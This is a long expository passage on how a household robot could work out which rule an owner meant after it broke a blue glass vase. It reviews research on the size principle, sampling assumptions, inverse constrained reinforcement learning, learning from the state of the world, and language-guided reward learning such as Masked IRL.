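Each rule about the vase also has a broader version. An owner who objects when the robot breaks glass may mean "do not break glass" or "make sure no glass gets broken". Under the broader rule, the robot should catch a glass that the cat has pushed off the table, and perhaps shut the cat in the kitchen.

Philosophers have long asked why people read most moral rules in the narrower way. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposes the size principle as an answer. The promises a child breaks are a subset of all the promises anyone breaks. If adults correct only the child's own conduct, the examples fit both "do not break promises" and "keep promise-breaking to a minimum", but the first rule becomes more probable because it covers fewer cases. *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules* (May, 2023) notes that recorded conversations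 with children suggest they do often hear only about what they themselves should or shouldn't do.

In experiments by Nichols and colleagues, a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome led participants to infer that the rule prohibited only causing it, not also allowing it. The size principle alone doesn't easily explain such a firm conclusion. If the robot causes half of all glass breakages and could have prevented the other half, the broader rule covers twice as many cases as the narrower one, so one example of the robot breaking a glass favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. The participants probably already expected rules to be about causing things.

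### Expectations learned from other rules

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) asked whether people are born with that expectation or learn it from the rules they already know, most of which prohibit acts. An expectation learned this way is an overhypothesis, Nelson Goodman's term for a generalization about a family of more specific ones. For example, "this owner's rules are usually about materials" is an overhypothesis that covers the rule "do not break glass."

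They ran three studies:

- In one, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules that also prohibited allowing it. Those who had learned the broader kind were more likely to think that a new rule prohibited allowing an outcome too.
- Another compared people who had learned one of these broader rules with people who had learned three. Three produced the stronger expectation.
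- The last used laws that punish only deliberate acts and laws that also punish accidents. After reading laws of the second type, people more often thought that a new rule covered accidents.

These results show that a few rules can shift what people expect of the next one, but not that the original expectation was learned, since experience could also modify an inborn one. The ability appears early. Dewar and Xu (2010), in *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, found that 9-month-old infants who had seen a few objects from some categories formed a generalization about categories in general.

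An overhypothesis can break the tie that the size principle leaves between glass and vases. Suppose the owner has already explained three of her rules to the robot: no bleach on marble, no wet cloths on wood and no scouring pads on steel. All three concern materials. If the robot starts by treating every possible share of material rules, as opposed to object-type rules, as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next rule a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 of concerning a material. That favours glass over vases by 4 to 1. These odds come from her own rules rather than from the survey of 100 owners, so they could be right about her even if she is unusual.

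It could also be wrong about her. May points out that many everyday complaints are about omissions, such as unwashed dishes and unanswered emails. A robot that has learned only rules against doing things would be badly prepared for an owner who expects it to catch the falling glass.

### Whom a rule covers

Rules may also cover only some people. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) tested whether people infer this from the size of the group in which they see violations. In the study, 480 adults read about an island with about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, the inhabitants belonged to two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, with the words "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether the rule also applied to a ribbon-wearer from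 the other group.

| Violators' group as a share of the island | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Size principle with equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | under 0.2% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

The adults' judgments shifted in the direction the size principle predicts. If the rule covered everyone, four violators would be unlikely to all come from a small minority but could easily all come from a large majority. When the whole island belonged to one group, 72% applied the rule even to a visitor of a different kind.

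However, people extended the rule to outsiders much more readily than the formula predicts. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior in favour of inclusive rules. Some such prior is necessary because, as they note, if every logically possible rule has the same prior, the best hypothesis under the size principle contains only the examples, so the learner doesn't generalize.

A stronger prior doesn't fully explain the figures, though. If we treat the share of participants as a probability, matching the 28% requires prior odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the inclusive rule, while matching the 48% requires only about 2 to 1. People seem to have responded less strongly to the group's size than four independent draws would justify.

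The researchers also tested 120 children aged 5 to 8, using the 20% and 80% groups. Among the 7- and 8-year-olds, 33% of the usable responses limited the rule to the violators' group when it was a small minority, compared with 18% when it was the majority. The younger children mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions, but when children described the rule in their own words, their answers varied with the group's size.

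### How closely people follow the size principle

Infants respond to how an experimenter seems to choose her examples. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) showed 30 infants, aged about 15 months, a box of blue and yellow balls. An experimenter took out three blue balls and squeezed each one to make it squeak, then handed the infant a yellow ball that made no sound. When three-quarters of the balls in the box were blue, 80% of the infants squeezed the yellow ball, compared with 33% when only a quarter were blue. Drawing three blue balls in a row from a mostly yellow box suggests that she was picking the squeaky ones, and therefore that yellow balls don't squeak.

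In their model, the infant infers at the same time how the experimenter chooses and which balls squeak. Let β be the share of blue balls, n the number she takes out, and α the prior probability that she chooses only from the squeaky ones. The evidence that all balls squeak, relative to the evidence that only blue ones do, is

L = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α)βⁿ).

With α at 0.5, L is 0.59 for the mostly blue box and 0.03 for the mostly yellow one. If α is 0, she certainly draws at random, so L is always 1 and the infant learns nothing about yellow balls. Further experiments included cues that she was choosing randomly or selectively, and the infants' behaviour changed accordingly.

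Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, object that the model's short list of hypotheses is arbitrary. An infant might also wonder why the experimenter picked the yellow ball, or might think that a certain fraction of each colour squeaks. They count more than 7,560 equally reasonable models. The difference between 80% and 33% is still good evidence that infants consider the contents of the box, but it's weaker evidence for this formula.

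Adults follow the size principle unevenly. Fernbach asked 41 students to compare two arguments that raccoons have some biological property. One cited three similar animals, such as lions, tigers and house cats, and the other cited only one of them. The strong-sampling group was told that the examples came from random pages in a section of a book that covered only animals with the property. Seeing only cats in three examples should then suggest that the property is limited to cats, which weakens the argument about raccoons. This group preferred the single example 30% of the time and the three examples 43% of the time. Students given weak-sampling instructions preferred the three examples 73% of the time. The instructions clearly made a difference, but most judgments in the strong-sampling group still went against the principle.

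Navarro and colleagues looked for a gradual version of the effect. They gave 22 students examples such as several temperatures at which a bacterium survives, and asked how likely it was to survive at others. They then added more examples, often without extending the range on one side. Under strong sampling, people should become less willing to generalize beyond that edge. The students' estimates fell by 2.3 percentage points on average, and estimates fell by 3.0 points in a second experiment with 20 people. Individuals differed widely, with some making no adjustment and a few behaving as pure strong sampling predicts. It made no detectable difference whether the story implied that a helpful guide had chosen the examples or that the participant had gathered them more or less at random.

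A more obvious difference in who chose the examples can change how learners generalize. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* describes a word-learning study by Xu and Tenenbaum in which learners saw the same examples but tended to generalize differently depending on whether the person who chose them knew what the word meant.

These experiments all study how people learn from examples. A robot needs a model of how people choose examples, which a designer can't infer from how learners behave.

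### Accidents are not demonstrations

The size principle assumes that examples come from the forbidden class. Partington and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, state this as an explicit assumption: the learner takes violations to be random, independent draws from the true rule. A household robot rarely has reason to think so. The blue glass vase broke because it stood on a side table where the robot cut a corner. The probability of the event together with its label is

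P(event, label | rule) = P(event) × P(label | event, rule),

and the owner's rule appears only in the last factor. This is weak sampling, and it leaves the candidates exactly as probable, relative to one another, as they were before.

Querying doesn't change this if the robot chooses the questions, as in the approval format of Saisubramanian and colleagues, because the owner then doesn't choose which outcomes she judges. Navarro and colleagues likewise say that weak sampling is the true model when an experimenter picks the cases and supplies the labels.

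One reply is that people choose what to comment on. The owner sees much of what the robot does but mentions very little of it, so she may still be choosing what to mention from the things she minds. This is true in some houses, and a small calculation shows which ones.

Suppose that in one week the robot breaks the blue glass vase and three clear drinking glasses, and pushes a blue cushion aside four times. On Sunday the owner mentions one thing that bothered her, the vase. If she picks at random from everything she minded, the probability that she picks the vase is 1 under the vase rule, 1/4 under the glass rule and 1/5 under the rule about blue objects. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities of the three rules are 0.69, 0.17 and 0.14. Her choice is therefore evidence for the vase rule over the glass rule, which the examples alone could not provide.

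The sizes in this calculation are numbers of actual events during the week, not possible outcomes. If the robot broke the vase and did nothing else that any of the rules forbids, all three sizes are 1 and we learn nothing from her comment beyond the label itself. This is the case in the running example, where the only other recorded event is that the robot moved a brown stool.

The calculation also assumes that she saw everything and had no other reason to single out the vase. If she was out when the drinking glasses broke, she couldn't have mentioned them. If the vase was the most expensive item, she might mind all the broken glass but complain only about the vase, and the robot would wrongly infer that she objects only to broken vases.

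People draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, told 80 adults about a farm where an older mouse teaches the others two rules. Half read that mice must not visit the red barn or the yellow barn, and the rest read that mice are allowed to visit them. Neither version gave a rule for the green barn. People who had read the prohibitions rated visiting the green barn as permissible (5.74 on a scale from 1 to 6), while those who had read the permissions did not (1.93).

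An owner who sits down and lists what the robot must not do may well expect it to draw the same conclusion as the participants. In the story, though, the mice's book contained only two rules, so participants knew the list was complete. An owner who shouts at the sound of breaking glass hasn't given the robot a complete list of what it must not do.

Even deliberate teaching may not match the size principle. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* notes that many studies contrast random examples with helpful ones, rather than weak sampling with strong sampling. A helpful owner who meant "do not break glass" would show the robot a clear drinking glass rather than a blue glass vase, because the vase also fits the other two rules. If she shows the vase, she may mean something about blue glass vases, or she may not have thought about what else the robot might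 conclude.

### What a wrong sampling assumption costs

Suppose the robot has accidentally broken three blue glass vases and considers the four rules in the earlier table. Under weak sampling with equal priors, the probability that breaking a clear drinking glass is forbidden is 0.25, since only one of the four rules forbids it. With a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 2.5, so the robot would take a two-step detour to avoid breaking one. If it wrongly assumes strong sampling, the probability is about 0.015 and the expected penalty is 0.15, so it won't take even one extra step.

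The mistake also gets worse with repetition. After ten such accidents, the robot would assign the glass rule a millionth of the probability it assigns the narrow one, although none of the accidents was evidence about which rule is correct. With error-free labels, a single objection to a broken drinking glass would correct the mistake, but only after a glass had been broken.

The opposite mistake mostly wastes time. Suppose an owner deliberately picks the three varied examples: the blue vase, the green vase and the drinking glass. A robot that assumes weak sampling assigns a probability of 0.5 to rules that forbid even touching an unbroken glass, so it would walk four extra steps to avoid moving one. Under strong sampling the probability is 0.11, and it would walk only one extra step. Unless the detours are long or the owner is in a hurry, the extra walking does less harm than breaking things.

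A compromise between the two assumptions is less of a safeguard than it seems. Navarro and colleagues propose a model in which each example has a probability θ of being strongly sampled:

P(x | h) = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|,

where |X| is the number of possible outcomes, here 16. Even with θ at 0.1, each broken blue glass vase favours the narrowest rule over the glass rule by 1.9 to 1. Three favour it by 7 to 1 and ten by about 700 to 1. Any θ above zero eventually leads to the same conclusion as strong sampling, so a robot with a long record of similar accidents would still become overconfident.

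The robot could instead try to infer how its examples arose, as in the infant model. To do this, it needs a good estimate of how likely the accidents were. Suppose it gives a 10% prior probability to the owner having selected all three broken vases, and assumes that otherwise each accident was equally likely to have any of the 16 outcomes. Three identical accidents would be so improbable that the robot infers deliberate selection and favours the narrowest rule over the glass rule by 56 to 1. If it recognizes that blue glass vases line its usual route and that nine out of ten of its accidents will involve one, the odds are only 1.15 to 1.

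The robot can usually tell whether the owner presented an example herself or was reacting to something it had done, because it was there. Its software can record this with each label and apply the size principle only to examples she presented. It would then treat the broken vase on the side table as an accident, and the glass, vase and blue rules would keep the probabilities its prior gave them.

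## Which further observations separate the candidates

A prior gives the robot a guess about which rule the owner meant. To correct a wrong guess, the robot needs outcomes that the rules penalize differently, and we can count how many it needs.

### Four labels for sixteen rules

All 16 rules that list required features fit the broken blue glass vase. A yes/no label on another outcome eliminates the rules inconsistent with it, but in the worst case at least half of the remaining rules survive. Three labels can therefore leave two rules, so the robot needs at least log₂(16) = 4 labels to be sure of finding the right one.

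Four further observations are enough to separate the candidates if each outcome changes exactly one feature of the original vase. The labels below come from an owner who means "do not break glass".

| Outcome | Feature removed | Owner's label | Is the feature required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green glass vase, broken | *blue* | penalized | no |
| Blue glass bowl, broken | *vase* | penalized | no |
| Blue ceramic vase, broken | *glass* | permitted | yes |
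| Blue glass vase, moved but unbroken | *broke* | permitted | yes |

Each outcome lacks one of the four features and has the other three, so a rule can permit it only by requiring the missing feature for a penalty. The owner can judge all four outcomes from photographs, so nothing has to be broken.

With ten features, separating the candidates would take ten labels, compared with 1,023 if any pattern of penalties is possible. Labeling a badly chosen outcome, such as the moved stool, wastes a label.

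With the minimum of four labels, every possible set of answers fits exactly one rule, so the robot can't detect a mistake. If the owner presses the wrong button 2% of the time, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of the four labels is wrong. The assumed form of the rule may also be wrong, as it was for the owner who objects to breaking anything that is glass or a vase. Her four answers would fit "do not break anything", and the robot would need a fifth label, on a broken mug, to detect the error.

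### Learning across several tasks

If the robot can learn only from what happens in the house described earlier, which contains just blue glass vases and brown wooden stools, it cannot observe any of the first three outcomes in the table. It needs different surroundings, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) works out how much that variety helps.

A person's reward can be divided into two parts. One part, θ⋆, is the same in every task and includes things like her dislike of broken glass. The other, R, belongs to the current task, such as fetching tea, and the robot knows it. The person acts to maximize θ⋆ + R. Her behaviour in a single task fits infinitely many versions of θ⋆, but any two versions that differ by more than an added constant lead to different optimal behaviour in some task.

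If the robot can choose the tasks, it can find θ⋆ by binary search. Suppose the penalty for breaking the vase is somewhere between 0 and 16. The robot sets a task with a reward of 8 for breaking the vase and watches whether the owner breaks it. Her choice halves the range, and four such tasks narrow it to a width of 1. Amin and colleagues construct tasks that run this search for every state at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the number of states. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine each of them to within 0.01.

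The second setting is more realistic, because real owners won't break vases for a robot's experiment. Tasks can arrive in any order, including the least helpful one. The robot proposes a plan for each task, and the owner demonstrates a better one only if the robot's plan is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε. The robot keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of possible rewards, that contains every reward still consistent with the demonstrations, and it plans using the reward at the centre. After each mistake, the owner's demonstration rules out every reward on one side of a cut through the centre, and the robot fits a smaller ellipsoid around the rest.

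With d features, the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε).

For four features and a tolerance of 0.1 on the normalized scale, the upper bound is about 175 mistakes. In the worst case, any algorithm provably makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the tolerance. If the robot carries out its plans before the owner checks them, some of these mistakes will break objects.

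The limit on mistakes doesn't guarantee that the robot ever learns the rule, because in the house of blue glass vases it can behave perfectly under the wrong one. Amin and colleagues show that even complete freedom to choose the task rewards doesn't help in such a house. Every plan there breaks exactly as many glass objects as vases, so moving a penalty of 10 from *glass* to *vase* leaves every plan's total unchanged, whatever the task rewards are. If the robot could also reach a drinking glass, a plan that broke it would have a different total under each penalty.

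### Inferring constraints from detours

The owner's behaviour can also help separate the candidates. If she regularly walks the long way round, something probably makes the short way unacceptable. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses this idea to infer which states or actions a person treats as forbidden.

In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a known map of the environment and a known task reward. They assume a noisily rational person who never takes a forbidden route and takes each allowed route with probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the route's total reward. They then look for the constraint that makes the observed routes most likely.

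Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the owner can reach the living room in 5 steps past the side table, 8 through the hall or 12 through the garden. Without any constraint, she would be predicted to take the hall only 4.7% of the time. If she in fact always takes the hall, adding a constraint that forbids the route past the table raises the predicted probability of that choice to 98%. Forbidding the garden as well raises it to 100%.

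A method that only maximized this probability would also forbid the garden, along with everything else the owner never did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most probability from routes she didn't take. They stop when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a threshold. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed routes, which here is the negative logarithm of the hall's probability. The ban on the side table reduces the divergence by 3.03, and the ban on the garden reduces it by 0.02. At the threshold of 0.1 used in their experiments, the method keeps only the ban on the side table.

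The method was tested on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The known reward came from earlier walks across the empty space. The method found the obstacle in the middle, but it also added three constraints that didn't exist. It can infer a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so one careless shortcut past the side table would keep it from finding the owner's rule.

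*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended the approach to continuous environments, with a neural network that estimates whether each action is allowed.

The robot can't learn from any of this why the owner avoids the side table, because "keep away from glass", "keep away from vases" and "keep away from blue objects" all rule out the same route and raise the hall's probability to the same 98%. Separating them requires another shortcut in the house, perhaps past some drinking glasses, and an owner with a reason to use it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) therefore looks for constraints shared by demonstrations of different tasks. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) also uses varied tasks, because constraints learned from a single task tend to forbid too much.

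### When the smallest explanation protects too little

A learner that prefers few constraints assumes that the owner has few. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call inferring constraints from demonstrations an ill-posed problem, because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. A common way to choose among them is to keep the set of forbidden actions small.

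Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep a whole set of explanations instead, the feasible cost set. It contains the cost functions under which the expert's behaviour is optimal and which assign extra cost to as few actions as possible. Costs here include those of later steps. For a known task reward, every action falls into one of three cases:

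| Action | Its cost compared with the expert's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The expert takes it | the same |
| The expert doesn't take it, although it would earn more | higher |
| The expert doesn't take it, and it would earn no more | no higher |

The route past the side table is in the second row, because it would have saved the owner three steps. The garden is in the third row, and so is knocking over the drinking glasses in the kitchen if they have never stood in her way. She would gain nothing by breaking them, so the fact that she doesn't needs no explanation, and the smallest set leaves them unprotected. If someone later puts the glasses on the robot's shortest route, the robot will assign no penalty to breaking them.

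The smallest set thus penalizes too little whenever the demonstrator had no reason to do what the owner minds. In a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry's method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom right corner would rarely make that move anyway.

The opposite assumption is that anything unfamiliar is unsafe. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) makes this assumption and lets the robot use only behaviour that amounts to a mixture of safe demonstrations. This guarantees safety without requiring the task reward. It protects the drinking glasses if the features record them, but it rules out harmless behaviour that nobody has demonstrated.

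A ban and a penalty can also fit the same detour but lead to different behaviour later. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a shortcut earns 10 and a detour 9, and the expert takes the detour. A ban on the shortcut explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the shortcut's value to 8.5. If the detour earns only 8 in a new environment, the robot still takes it under the ban but takes the shortcut under the penalty.

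### When the task reward is unknown

Nearly all of these methods rely on knowing the task reward. If the owner takes a detour through the hall to collect her post, a robot that thinks she wants the shortest route will wrongly infer a rule about the side table. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that learn constraints from human comparisons because they need separate labels for the task and for safety, while real preferences usually mix the two.

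One remedy is to learn the reward first from the same behaviour, but constraints make that harder. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that knows the constraints and has to infer the reward. They prove that an active constraint, one whose limit the person's behaviour reaches, can enlarge the set of rewards that fit that behaviour.

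The smallest example has two actions. In household terms, suppose the owner values the shortcut at 2 and the detour at 0, and allows herself the shortcut on at most three trips in four. A noisily rational person with these values and no limit would take the shortcut 88% of the time, but because of the limit the owner takes it exactly 75% of the time.

Without a limit, a rate of 75% would mean the shortcut is worth log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10, more than the detour. With the limit, any difference of 1.10 or more produces the same behaviour, so the robot cannot tell a difference of 2 from one of 5. If the owner lifted the limit, she would use the shortcut on 88% of trips with a difference of 2 and on 99% with a difference of 5.

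They also prove, under some technical conditions, that a learned reward is guaranteed to work under all small changes in dynamics and all changes in the limits only if the data determine that reward up to an added constant. Restricting the possible rewards sometimes achieves this, but the designer must again choose the right features in advance.

### What an intact vase shows

A robot can learn something about people's preferences from the state of their house, before anyone demonstrates a task or complains. The blue glass vase had stood in the house for years before the robot broke it. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that someone who wanted a vase broken would have broken it, and someone who didn't care would probably have knocked it over at some point.

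The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the vase was to break without care. Suppose an owner who didn't care would have a 1% chance of breaking it each day, and one who did care would never break it. After 500 days, an intact vase favours the hypothesis that the owner cared by about 150 to 1. If the vase is on a high shelf and the daily chance is only 0.01%, the ratio after 500 days is about 1.05 to 1.

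In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. For a given reward, it sums the probabilities of all the action sequences by which a noisily rational person could have produced the current state of the room. It then adjusts the reward to make that state as likely as possible. The robot combines the adjusted reward with the reward for its own task.

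In one simulated room, a person called Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door and doesn't mention the vase in the way. Because the vase is still intact, the robot infers that Alice wants it kept that way, and walks around it.

In another room, the vase is far from any route Alice would have taken, so the robot learns almost nothing about it and breaks it. But when the robot does not know where Alice started and treats every starting position as equally likely, it avoids the vase, because some of the imagined routes then lead past it.

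Shah and colleagues describe a test with the same kind of ambiguity as the glass and vase rules. A toy train is running, and one of two batteries is gone. Alice may want the train to run, or she may dislike batteries, and they call these explanations nearly indistinguishable. The robot puts the remaining battery in the train, which satisfies both preferences. But if it found a drawer full of spare batteries, it would have a reason to get rid of them only if Alice disliked batteries.

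An intact blue glass vase likewise fits "keep glass intact" and "keep vases intact" equally well. This ambiguity didn't arise in the simulated rooms, because the researchers supplied the number of broken vases as a feature. They also gave the robot an exact model of how the world works.

In a real house, the condition of other objects may help separate the candidates. If the drinking glasses are chipped and cracked but every ceramic vase is flawless, the owner probably takes more care of vases than of glass. However, people replace broken glasses, so a full cupboard may look the same whether or not the owner minds breaking them.

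### Predictors trained to disagree

The methods above use whatever separating cases turn up. A robot can also search for them, but to do so it must track several candidates at once. An ordinary ensemble, several networks trained separately on the same examples, often fails to provide distinct candidates because its members tend to learn the same easy property.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents an earlier method for image and text classifiers that deals with this problem directly. In its example, the training photographs show only cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can sort them perfectly by animal or by background. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which of the two the designer meant.

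Their network has several output heads that make separate predictions from the same internal features. Training fits every head to the labelled examples while making the heads' predictions on a second, unlabelled set as statistically independent as possible. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because one head could use the same property as another and give the opposite answers. They then get labels for the examples where the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

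In one test, every labelled photograph of a waterbird had a water background and every landbird had a land background. The researchers then measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, using two heads or two ensemble members:

| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen with extra labels | 36.0% |
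| Heads trained to disagree, best head chosen with extra labels | 82.4% |

The extra labels barely helped the ordinary ensemble because neither of its members had learned the intended property well. With disagreeing heads, four labels gave better results than two other training methods achieved with 128. But on a standard benchmark of celebrity photographs, disagreeing heads scored 55.0% on the worst group, while a competing method scored 81.1% when its designers could tune it using group labels.

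For the vase, the robot would need unlabelled pictures in which glass, vases and the colour blue occur in different combinations. More pictures of blue glass vases would not produce useful differences between the heads' predictions. Two heads might also learn the rules about vases and blue objects but not the rule about glass, and then no label could select the glass rule.

Adaptive feedback selection, described earlier, is another way to choose questions. A robot can also choose them for their effect on its next decision.

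### Moving the object instead of the robot

People often correct a robot by pushing its arm, which changes many things at once. Pulling the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the cup next to the laptop, lengthens its path and changes its posture. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes correcting the surroundings instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves an object until the motion becomes acceptable, so only the object's new position can explain the improvement.

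Ngui and colleagues designed a system for extended reality, where a virtual robot can pass over a laptop without damaging anything. A person provides a few traces that run from a bad arrangement to a good one, and a neural network learns a score that falls along each trace. The researchers compared an existing method with three new models. The relational model receives the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, while the two graph models have to infer spatial relations. The researchers generated the traces themselves and ran every test with five random seeds. They haven't yet done a user study.

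In the most relevant test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but could ignore a cup next to it. No model learned from pushes on the robot that only the laptop mattered. The relational model learned a score close to the correct one from traces in which the laptop moved away. The graph models marked too wide an area as bad, and the older method failed to connect the score with the laptop.

Moving an object shows which object matters, but not which of its properties does. If the owner takes the blue glass vase off the side table, she removes something blue, something glass and a vase at once. To tell these apart, she would have to replace it with a blue ceramic vase or a green glass one and watch the robot repeat its path. These are the one-feature changes that made four labels sufficient. Extended reality makes such changes easy, and Ngui and colleagues mention swapping an empty cup for a full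 one.

One experiment tested a rule that depends on a property, "avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup". It used ordinary robot traces with an open cup, plus traces with a closed cup that the person marked as making no difference. Both graph models came close to zero error for the closed cup. The older method, which received no information about whether the cup was open, gave the same scores in both cases.

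### Features that nobody varies

The older method's failure with the cups suggests that all these approaches can choose or interpret observations using only the properties the learner can represent. A robot with no feature for "open" will never ask to compare an open cup with a closed one.

Suppose the owner's real rule is "do not break anything that belonged to my grandmother", and the vase was an heirloom. The robot, which has only its four features, shows her four ordinary items from a shop catalogue: a broken green glass vase, a broken blue glass bowl, a broken blue ceramic vase and an unbroken blue glass vase. She permits all four. The robot concludes that a penalty requires all four features and adopts the rule "do not break blue glass vases". This rule leaves her grandmother's white china mug unprotected, even though every label was correct and each question was as informative as the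 robot could make it.

More questions of the same kind won't reveal the problem as long as every test object comes from the catalogue. An unplanned observation might, for example if the robot breaks the mug and she objects, which rules out every candidate. Asking her about photographs of objects picked at random from her own shelves could reveal the problem without damage. A designer therefore has a reason to use some labels on random questions, even though they are usually less efficient.

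## Stating the property or the reason in words

The owner who permitted all four catalogue items could have prevented the misunderstanding by telling the robot that the vase had been her grandmother's. An explanation can name a property that nobody thought to vary and can rule out many candidates at once, though how many depends on how the robot interprets it.

### What "because it was glass" rules out

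In the world of 16 outcomes, if the rule can take any form, the examples of the broken blue glass vase and the moved stool leave 16,384 candidate rules. Suppose the owner now adds that she objected to the broken vase "because it was glass".

On a narrow reading, she means only that the same accident with a ceramic vase would have been fine. Her remark is then equivalent to one more permitted example, a broken blue ceramic vase, and leaves 8,192 candidates. On a broad reading, she also means that colour and type of object make no difference. That leaves only two candidates, "do not break glass" and "do not touch glass". Getting from 16,384 candidates to two using only labelled examples would take 13 labels.

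People probably intend something like the broad reading most of the time. But if the conversation was about vases, she may have meant only glass vases. She was looking at a broken vase and had no reason to mention the breaking, so neither reading settles whether the robot may touch glass, and a robot that took her words literally might refuse to wash the dishes.

The remark also helps only if the robot can connect the word to a feature. A robot with no record of who owned what cannot apply a rule about the grandmother's belongings.

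### Learning what the word refers to

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that closely resembles the vase problem. They put simulated agents in a room with four objects and rewarded them for choosing the odd one out. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three could account for the reward. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture.

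Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Other agents also had to predict a sentence that explained the choice and mentioned only one of the three properties. In the test, these agents followed the property from their explanations more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had been the same for all agents.

In related tasks, explanations unrelated to the situation did not help. Giving agents the explanation as an input, instead of training them to predict it, did not help either. The agents also started with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions to learn what the words referred to, so telling such an agent "because it was glass" once would not help.

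### How Masked IRL uses an instruction

A pretrained language model has already learned how people use the word "glass". *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses such models to help a robot arm learn how a person wants it to carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a human. A person who demonstrates a path that curves around the laptop might want the arm to stay away from the laptop, stay close to the human or just move in curves. The method uses the person's instruction to choose among these explanations.

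Nineteen numbers describe each moment: the position and rotation of the robot's hand, the positions of the human and the laptop, and the height of the table. The language model GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of these numbers, and marks each number 1 if it is relevant to the instruction and 0 if it isn't. The resulting list is called a mask. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask marks only the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant.

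A neural network then learns a reward r from the demonstrations and the instruction. One part of its training loss, L_IRL, is low when a noisily rational person with that reward would probably have produced the demonstrations. The other part makes the network ignore irrelevant numbers. The training program takes a state s from a demonstration, adds random noise to a single number j to get s⁽ʲ⁾, and measures how much the reward changes:

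L_mask = average of Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Total loss = L_IRL + λ L_mask

The sum runs over the states in a demonstration and the 19 numbers, and m_j is the mark for number j. The factor 1 − m_j is zero for relevant numbers, so the network can respond to those freely. The constant λ weights the second part, and the researchers set it to 10 in simulation and 1 on a real robot.

A simpler method would replace every number marked irrelevant with zero before the network receives it, so if GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network can never learn about the laptop. With the masking loss, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark. In the simulated tests, the zeroing method worked well with perfect masks and poorly with GPT-4o's, while Masked IRL worked with both.

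For the vase, a mask based on "because it was glass" would mark *vase* and *blue* as irrelevant. The loss would then push the network to penalize breaking a green glass vase or a blue glass bowl as heavily as breaking the original vase. It would not directly protect a clear drinking glass, which is neither blue nor a vase, because the loss changes only one feature at a time. A network that penalized broken glass only when it was blue or a vase would have a masking loss of zero on this example. Using more varied examples or changing all the irrelevant features together would fix this.

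Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who cared about up to five things, such as the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. They measured how often the learned reward gave the higher score to the better of two new trajectories. An earlier method, which gave the network the instruction but no mask, needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do equally well. On a real robot arm, with demonstrations from two experts, GPT-4o's masks reduced the gap between the chosen trajectories and the best available ones by 44.8% compared with the earlier method. Perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%.

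### When the instruction is itself ambiguous

People often give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" or "Table". Hwang and colleagues added a step before the masking to handle these. GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points, then rewrites the instruction to explain the difference. If the demonstration keeps farther from the table than the shortest path does, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the table". If several explanations fit, the model is supposed to list them all.

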